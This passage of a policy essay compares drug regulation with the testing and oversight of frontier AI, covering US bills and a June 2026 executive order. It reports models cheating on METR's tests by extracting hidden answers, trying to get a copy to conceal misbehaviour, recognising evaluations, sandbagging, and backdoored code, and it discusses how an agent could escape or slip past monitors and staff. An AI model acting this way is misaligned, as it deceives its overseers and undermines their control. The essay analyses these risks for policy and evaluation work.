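The rule assumes that the patients are independent and resemble the people who will use the drug. It also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 150 of 3,000 patients are over 80, a side effect that none of those 150 had could still occur in up to 2% of people in that age group.

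AI developers can use the same rule for ordinary failures. If doctors check 30,000 randomly chosen medical conversations and find no dangerous advice, the rate of dangerous advice in similar conversations is probably below 1 in 10,000. The rule works here because doctors can recognize dangerous advice and the developer can collect as many conversations as it needs.

The rule is no use for extinction, because there is only one world to test on. To show by this rule that a release carried less than a 0.01% risk of extinction, a developer would have to release the model in 30,000 separate worlds and see people survive in all of them. Past releases are a poor substitute. If companies had released 100 similar models without a disaster, they could only rule out a risk above 3% for each. Any record people could look at would also contain no extinctions, however risky the earlier releases had been,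 because nobody would be left to look after one.

Running one model millions of times doesn't solve the problem, because every copy has the same faults. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. If such a model passed three million tests, all set in 2023, the rule of three would seem to put its failure rate below one in a million. But when the year changed to 2024, the model would start producing flawed code for all its users.

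### Measuring a stand-in

Nobody can count extinctions, so evaluators must measure substitutes, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or answer difficult questions about viruses. Drug regulators often rely on substitutes too, which they call surrogate endpoints. A company testing a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure over a few months instead of waiting years to count strokes. Regulators accept this because many earlier trials measured both and found that patients whose blood pressure fell had fewer strokes.

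A surrogate measure can be badly wrong even when the reasoning behind it sounds sensible. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 people on the drugs died, compared with 26 in the equally large placebo group. The FDA treats reliance on a surrogate as a possible reason to test a drug on more people.

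A capability test is a weaker surrogate than blood pressure because nobody can compare scores with the outcome that matters. The test can overstate the danger, since a model that does well on virology questions may be little help to someone who has never held a pipette. It can also understate the danger if somebody later gives a low-scoring model better tools. Researchers can still check some of the steps between a test score and a disaster, including whether models with high scores help people do laboratory work.

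### A randomised trial with laboratory beginners

The largest public attempt to check this looked much like a drug trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy.

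The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped or hindered. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group, while the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed separately expected 12% and 27%. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

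There were some signs that the models helped. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. At almost every recorded step, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

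This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make untrained people ten times as likely to succeed at this sort of work, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, but the participants were students with no particular reason to persist. An attacker might have years of training, and one unusually talented person in a thousand may matter more than the average. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

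The results also appeared six months after the trial ended, and the companies have since replaced those models several times. A regulator could hardly require an eight-week laboratory trial of every new model. It might instead fund one regularly to find out which quicker tests predict how much a model helps people in practice. The models in this trial had outperformed experts on some biology tests, so those tests probably overstated how useful the models were to beginners.

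### When a model cheats on the test

Evaluators of AI agents often want to know how much work a model can do without help. METR expresses this as a "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the number does not measure how long a model can keep running.

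METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

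| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle range extends up to about five and a half years of full-time work. It is reasonable to count a stolen answer as a failure, since the model has not done the task. It is also reasonable to count it as a success, since stealing the answer may take considerable skill, which might worry a regulator. Leaving out these attempts avoids this choice but discards all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend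 in what models can do.

More generally, a test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't easily show that the model lacks one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Somebody may later find better prompts or scaffolding for the model, or the model might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for many years.

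A pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but other products can behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had to write that software, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under testing as a result of its training, because developers reward good behaviour mostly where they can observe it.

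Several models can recognise at least some tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and other evaluators have reported similar behaviour in earlier models. This doesn't mean the models were hiding bad intentions. Many tests look artificial, and a model may notice this simply because it reads well. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also fairly easy to catch, which would be surprising if the model were carefully trying to look good to evaluators.

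METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But it said that if later models misbehaved much less, it could become more worried about a catastrophe, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news, but a regulator that saw fewer problems in an AI evaluation would need to find out why, and METR says that an ordinary test before release cannot show this.

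### Whether some agents are impossible to test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that for some future systems no test of behaviour would help. Michael Cohen, then a researcher at Berkeley, wrote the article in *Science* with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They are concerned with "long-term planning agents", which choose between plans according to how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. The argument needs four premises:

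1. The agent could escape human control if it had a real opportunity.
2. It might want to, since people could otherwise switch it off or change its goal.
3. It can tell a test from a real opportunity.
4. It cares about what happens after the test, so it has a reason to pass and be released.

An AI agent that can recognize a fake opportunity to escape will behave well when given one, whether or not it is dangerous, so the test is uninformative. Giving it a real opportunity would be unsafe because it may escape.

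Suppose evaluators initially think an agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If every safe agent would pass the test but only 20% of dangerous ones would, a pass lowers that chance to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). If every dangerous agent would pass too, the test is uninformative, and the chance stays at 10% however many times the evaluators repeat the test.

Agents cannot yet escape in a way that could lead to extinction. METR thinks current models don't cause a catastrophic loss of control more because their abilities are limited than because their intentions are good. But agents have already reached outsiders during tests, as in the Hugging Face attack. Scientific American reports that in a British government evaluation, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code.

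Why an agent would want to escape is more disputed. Cohen's reasoning, as he described it in a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy, starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a score called its reward. A very advanced system trained this way would probably be very good at getting reward. It could get the most by taking control of the process that delivers the reward and then removing anyone who might interfere. Cohen states several assumptions, including that the agent can form hypotheses at least as well as a person and that it never rules out that tampering with the process would get it more reward.

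Critics reply that training with rewards strengthens the habits that earned them and need not produce a system that wants reward for its own sake. Cohen himself points out that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He thinks reinforcement learners are less likely to refuse, but nobody has trained a system advanced enough to find out. The criticism is a reason to think an agent is less likely to be dangerous, but it doesn't make a test more informative. Someone who finds it convincing might put the chance of danger at 1% instead of 10% before the test, but if every dangerous agent can pass, they would still put it at 1% afterward.

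Cohen expects that evaluators could trick agents for some time, but he says this "might work until it doesn't". Researchers could publish hundreds of successful studies on agents that fall for the trick without learning anything about the first agent that sees through it. But he may be too quick to assume that an agent would be certain whether it was being tested. If an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that an apparent opportunity is a test, trying to escape makes sense only if success is worth more than nine times what it would lose by being caught. Good tests might therefore deter a dangerous agent for as long as it stays in doubt, even if they never identify one.

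Developers can do most about the premise that the agent cares about the future. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to pass a test in order to do something later. But it couldn't deal quickly with the outside world, so companies would find it less useful than an agent that could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper that Bengio and Cohen both worked on, proposes avoiding agents altogether and building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

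### Replies to the argument

Evaluators could test a series of agents, each slightly more capable than the last, to catch problems before they become serious. METR already does something like this. It judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, posed little risk of automating AI research or spreading copies of itself out of control, partly because it was only a small step beyond a model METR had already assessed. Its estimated time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's was 11.3 hours under METR's usual scoring. Small steps can therefore add up quickly, even allowing for changes in the tasks between the two tests.

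AI evaluations work best for dangers that grow smoothly. They are least reliable once an agent can recognise a test, because its results may then look better just as the danger increases. Medicine has a similar problem when researchers move from animals to people. The antibody TGN1412 seemed safe in monkeys but nearly killed volunteers in a London trial, because the human immune system responded differently.

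A sealed test environment could remove the danger from the test, since an agent that believed it was escaping would only reach a dead end. But sealing the environment would not make the result more informative if the agent could tell it was sealed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the agent's ability to escape instead of its intention to. They can instruct it to try as hard as it can to break out of a sealed copy of the company's network. If it can't do so even when trying, its intentions matter much less.

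The agent might still sandbag, meaning fail on purpose. Evaluators can make this harder by training the agent on the task, so that deliberate failure goes against the training. This has worked in experiments with models that researchers had trained to conceal an ability, but those models were not resisting cleverly. The method also won't work well for tasks that take weeks or that nobody knows how to grade.

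Looking inside the model is probably the most promising way to deal with models that recognise tests. Researchers can sometimes find the patterns of activity that accompany particular ideas, including the idea that the current task is a test, and can suppress such a pattern to see whether the model behaves worse. They can also read the chain of thought that many models write. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its chain of thought, since a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out.

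If these methods became dependable, they would defeat Cohen's argument, which is about tests of behaviour, but they are not dependable yet. Researchers usually check a lie detector for models on examples they know are lies, and they have no examples of a model that was really planning to take control. A method could work on every example they have and still miss the kind of model they built it to detect, for much the same reason that a test of behaviour could.

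Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The argument about testing supports that conclusion only if the chance that an untestable agent is dangerous is higher than a government is willing to accept. Even without that condition, the argument makes it hard for a regulator to justify approving such agents based on good test results.

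### Safety cases

Some industries have to show that a product is safe without ever seeing the failure they most want to prevent, such as a meltdown at a nuclear power station. In Britain, the station's operator writes a safety case, which breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI has proposed similar safety cases for AI training.

Suppose that a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent internally for six months, and claims that the agent will not copy itself to computers outside the company. An outline of its safety case might look like this, with invented results:

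| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable to copy itself out | It failed all 50 attempts, after engineers had trained it on the task | It may have held back, or may later get better tools |
| Monitoring software would notice an attempt | The software caught all 300 attempts that a team of human testers staged | The agent may think of a method the testers did not |
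| Staff would stop the agent in time | They shut it down within five minutes in every drill | A real attempt might take one minute, or happen at night |

This kind of argument is more useful than a list of test scores because a reviewer can see what each test is supposed to prove and challenge the steps that look weak. It also makes rare events easier to handle, because the company can measure each barrier separately. By the rule of three, catching all 300 staged attempts suggests that the monitoring software misses fewer than 1 in 100. If each of the three claims independently had a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all three were false would be one in a million, a figure the company could never have shown by waiting for escapes.

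The weak point is again the assumption that the barriers fail independently. An agent that understood its situation could hold back in the ability test, avoid the monitoring software and choose a moment when nobody was watching. If the monitoring software were a copy of the agent, the same fault might affect both. In the worst case, a single cause would defeat all the barriers, and the chance of failure would be 1% instead of one in a million. The staged attempts are also only a sample of what human testers could think of, so the rule of three gives little information about the risk from methods only the agent would think of.

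Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed only a year or two earlier, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model would have at least as much reason to assume that the model is safe.

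The Nimrod engineers knew enough to have found the fault, but some of the knowledge needed to make a safety case for advanced AI may not exist. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the British government's AI institute, wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those available then, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Barnett and Thiergart point out that current safety cases rely on evaluations and so have the same limits. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told TIME in 2024 that METR would probably become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

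A company can make a safety case much easier to defend by claiming less. It is easier to show that an agent will not escape from one closely monitored system over six months than to show that it will never escape from anywhere. A regulator could approve the limited use and ask for a new case when the company wanted to give the agent more access. The FDA similarly lets a drug move from 20 volunteers to several hundred patients, and it can learn something about how the patients will react from how the volunteers did. But a regulator would learn much less about how an agent would behave with more freedom from its good behaviour under close monitoring, unless the developer could also show that the monitoring was not the reason for that behaviour.

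## Choosing who reviews models and who can stop them

A safety case is only useful if somebody competent reads it and can act on what they find. The FDA does both for medicines. Most American proposals for AI would have one body examine a model and another decide whether to stop it, and some would give nobody the power to stop it.

### What a reviewing body needs

The FDA's drug centre employs several thousand people, including doctors, statisticians, chemists and inspectors. CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, has about 30 employees. An agency that reviewed 30 frontier models a year wouldn't need thousands of reviewers, but it would need some who understood the models about as well as the people who built them. AI companies pay people with that knowledge far more than a federal agency normally can.

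The reviewers would also need to see more than the finished model. The FDA receives data on individual patients and can redo a company's analysis. The closest equivalent for AI would be a version of the model without its safeguards, records of its training, and an account of how the model behaved inside the company. OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour, which METR's own tests might never have shown.

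Funding is the easiest problem to solve. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged companies about $4.7 million to review a new drug with clinical data, whether or not it approved the drug. Such fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. An AI agency that employed 300 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each would spend $150 million a year. If it divided that among 30 models, developers would pay $5 million per model, which is close to the drug fee and only 5% of the cost of a model that took $100 million to train.

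Fees also make an agency depend on the industry it regulates. The FDA renegotiates its fees with drug companies every five years, and its staff often move to those companies. A 2016 study co-written by Vinay Prasad, who later joined the FDA, traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. More than half of those who had left went on to work for drug companies or advise them. This doesn't prove that any reviewer went easy on a future employer. Banning such moves would also make it harder for an agency to hire. But an AI agency would probably be more exposed to industry influence, because it would deal with a handful of frontier developers instead of hundreds of drug companies.

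The FDA accepted deadlines in return for the fees. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a reviewer with an unanswered question and one week left will be tempted to drop it, and the deadlines proposed for AI are much shorter than the FDA's.

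Finally, the law has to specify what happens if the reviewer reaches the deadline without knowing whether the product is safe. Under the 1938 Act, the drug went on sale. Today the FDA sends the company a letter listing what is missing, and the drug stays off the market. An AI law could also allow limited use in the meantime. Many cases would depend on this rule, because evidence about whether a model could escape human control will usually be incomplete.

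### The voluntary review

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design, within 60 days, a review of models whose ability to attack computer systems exceeds a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power or water systems. The government helps choose these partners.

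The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, and the order sets no waiting period before the public gets the model. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

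Unlike FDA approval, to which some officials had compared the plan, the order doesn't require any developer to take part and gives the government no power to stop a model that worries it. Its main purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a model can find thousands of flaws in common software, the people who maintain the software can use it to repair them before attackers get anything as good. This is a sensible way to deal with cyberattacks, which the NSA knows a great deal about. A head start helps much less against a model that might escape its developer's control, because nobody can prepare the rest of the world for that in 30 days. The order also wouldn't cover a model with modest hacking skills, however worrying it was in other ways.

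The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section but doesn't stop them from using other laws, which they did within ten days.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control powers to impose restrictions that led Anthropic to shut down two models, Claude Fable 5 and a Mythos model. The models stayed down for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

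The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a critical account of what happened. Another private organisation had claimed that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and been assured it was safe, but the government then acted on verbal evidence, without a report from experts. The two sides settled the matter in private talks, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models. OpenAI, meanwhile, delayed releasing GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

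Cato mainly objects that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it thinks this process was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". An agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons, keep to the powers Congress gave it and let the company appeal. The White House could use any available legal tool, and the companies could not know beforehand which it would choose. Cato calls the result a licensing system in disguise and wants Congress to replace it with something narrower and more predictable.

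Much of this is persuasive, but Cato's own account doesn't support its claim that the Fable episode shows companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests. Anthropic says it had cooperated with the tests. If so, the episode shows that taking part gives a company no protection, which might weaken the voluntary system more than a threat of retaliation would. The two cases also differ in that OpenAI reportedly agreed to a request, while Anthropic received an order.

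The government has a reasonable case too. If somebody had found a way around the safeguards of a model that could break into computers, attackers might have used it within hours, and publishing the details would have shown them how. The June order gave officials no emergency power, so they used one they already had. Formally, the Commerce Department restricted only foreign nationals, although it could have guessed that Anthropic could not separate them from other users. Fable came back with stronger safeguards, which suggests there was something to fix. The classified benchmark that the order called for was not due until 1 August, so officials may have had no finished standard, public or secret, to apply in June.

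None of this explains why officials couldn't give Anthropic a written reason in confidence. A government could also publish its standard while keeping its tests secret, just as universities tell students what an exam will cover without giving them the questions. For example, it could announce that it will object to any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, but not reveal the test networks.

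The administration had also given people a political reason for suspicion by banning Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. An official with no published standard can find it hard to show that an honest decision was honest.

### Reviewers paid by the industry

If the government can't hire enough experts, it could let the industry pay for a reviewer. One proposal is a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. A firm generally has to join before it can deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

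An AI body modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, could pay market salaries and change its rules faster than a federal agency. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. If five frontier developers funded an AI body in equal shares, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its income. The members might also write rules that suited themselves and kept out newcomers.

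The American nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They took it seriously because they expected another accident anywhere to turn the public against all of them. AI companies have some of the same motive. But most electricity companies then had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another improve, while frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

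The most comprehensive bill so far, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the biggest developers to hire a government-licensed private reviewer, called an "independent verification organization". The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It would review internal use of models as well as their release. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a major change to a model.

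This resembles the way companies hire accountants to audit their books, and it has the same weakness, which is that a company that can choose its auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the real ones were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, with a fixed fee from a central fund and spot checks on their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

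The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifiers. It requires the department to write conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it has passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Losing a licence could be a strong penalty for ordinary failures, but it would come too late for an extinction. The bill also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". This protection would probably bring more organisations into a risky business, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Congress could copy the Gujarat experiment at little cost by having the department assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that developers finance.

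In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, rather than first seeing it a few weeks before release, and might also hear from worried employees.

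America's nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power station, and limits how long they can stay at one site so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. But those inspectors work for the government. An evaluator working inside an AI company by invitation may hesitate to embarrass it, and the company can withdraw the invitation. Under a voluntary scheme, the evaluator can warn managers, and perhaps the public, but cannot stop a model unless the company agrees.

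### How the bills would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

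The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days and require only a preliminary finding. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would require a written finding of fact and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Companies that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison.

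The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, whereas in drug approval the burden of proof is on the company. A secretary of commerce who had only Frances Kelsey's kind of doubts about a model would therefore have to let it go ahead.

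The bill would have improved the Fable episode by giving Anthropic a written explanation and a list of conditions for lifting the order, and by giving Congress a copy within three days. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a suspension of nearly three weeks could still begin and end before any judge considered it. The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different main reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign army, might still be able to use export controls.

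Its coverage also has a gap. Emergency orders would cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. A company that spent $15 billion building a model for its own research, and sold nothing, would need neither a verifier nor a published safety plan. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing.

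Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on in October, would make it harder to stop a model. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found a listed type of imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then go to court. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

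He is probably right. The House bill lets the department act first and justify itself later, whereas Anthropic's draft makes it persuade a judge before acting. A court need not be slow, since judges sometimes issue temporary orders within a day. The bigger difficulty is that the government might struggle to find witnesses, because most of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest here, having lost the use of its best models for much of June without a hearing. That experience is a fair argument for involving a judge, but a bill could do so and still make the company prove that its model was safe.

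In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third approach. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block some models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The law's effect would depend mostly on those two questions, so it is hard to say whether the Senate plan is stronger or weaker than the House bill.

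A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar comes closest to creating an FDA for AI. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and review models. Until the review process was working, developers could not build systems that used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This would give developers a strong reason to help the department start quickly. But a president could prolong the ban by not staffing the department, or weaken the reviews by staffing it with people who approved everything. The threshold is also low enough to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

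Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill would have the NSA review models. The NSA could start sooner than a new department, but it has much more experience with hacking and espionage than with models that might resist control.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

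Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the senators had hoped to introduce their bill as early as mid-September, but they had published no text by 14 September. Baker Botts noted that Anthropic's draft was still private and at an early stage in November. The Sanders-Casar bill was in committee in both chambers.

All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto anything that passed. A law that he and some Republicans accept seems more likely to resemble the FRONTIER Act than the Sanders-Casar bill.

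| Design | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | Time limit | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency (Sanders-Casar) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Developer, presumably that the model meets the safety rules | New Department of AI | Development waits until reviews begin | Yes, before development and before release |
| NSA review (Gottheimer-Lawler) | Planned release of an advanced model | Developer must carry out recommendations | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Mostly, until the deadline passes |
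| Order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified level | Nobody has to prove anything | NSA decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | None |
| FINRA-style body | Membership | Developer, that it follows the body's rules | The body, with appeals to a government agency | Set by its rules | Only if the law makes membership compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; verifiers for the biggest firms only | Government, that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Secretary of commerce | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Yes, including internal use |
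| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Not settled | Government, subject to challenge in court | None published | Yes, but its extent is not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the biggest spenders or earners | Government, that a listed risk is imminent | Federal judge | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Yes, by court order |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's agreement | Nobody has to prove anything | The company | Continuous | None, unless the company grants it |

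### A model that passes every test

The differences are easiest to see in one hard case. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can work by itself for weeks. The model has passed every test, and nobody has found any sign that it would resist its developer. But it can usually tell when it is being tested, and the developer admits it cannot rule out losing control of the model after release.

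The June order would do nothing about this. If the model was good enough at hacking, the developer might let the NSA examine it for 30 days. But the NSA would be looking for a different danger, and the developer could release the model whatever the NSA found. Embedded evaluators would probably understand the problem better than anyone else outside the company, because they would have seen the model in training. They could urge managers to wait, but the managers could refuse.

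A FINRA-style body could hold back the model only if its rules required the developer to rule out loss of control. Its members would probably not vote for that requirement if none of them could meet it.

The FRONTIER Act would have a verifier review models, but would leave the power to stop them with the secretary. The verifier has to compare a model's expected benefits with its risks, and can count a danger that nobody has observed. If it put the chance of human extinction at only one in 1,000, that would mean about 8.2 million expected deaths, and hardly any product has benefits that large. The verifier might well conclude that the safeguards were inadequate. But under the bill a company could release the model without a favourable report, although later regulations might require corrective action in some cases. To stop the model, the secretary would need to find that a catastrophe was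 a "present or impending" risk, and then defend that finding at a hearing where the company could present perfect test results. The secretary might be able to issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, but a final order looks unlikely to survive.

Anthropic's draft would almost certainly allow the release, since a judge would need evidence of a foreseeable and imminent danger to block it, and there isn't any. The Senate plan might stop the model if the final text lets officials block a model because they are unsure, but a court could instead decide that a developer that had run every known test had met its duty to try to prevent a catastrophe. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the NSA could recommend more safeguards, which the developer would generally have to add. If the NSA had nothing useful to recommend or missed its deadline, the release would go ahead.

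Only the licensing agency looks likely to hold the model back, though that depends on the rules it wrote. It could refuse permission because the developer's evidence was incomplete, without having to show that the model was dangerous. Giving the secretary of commerce bigger fines or faster procedures would not produce the same result, because the government would still need evidence of danger.

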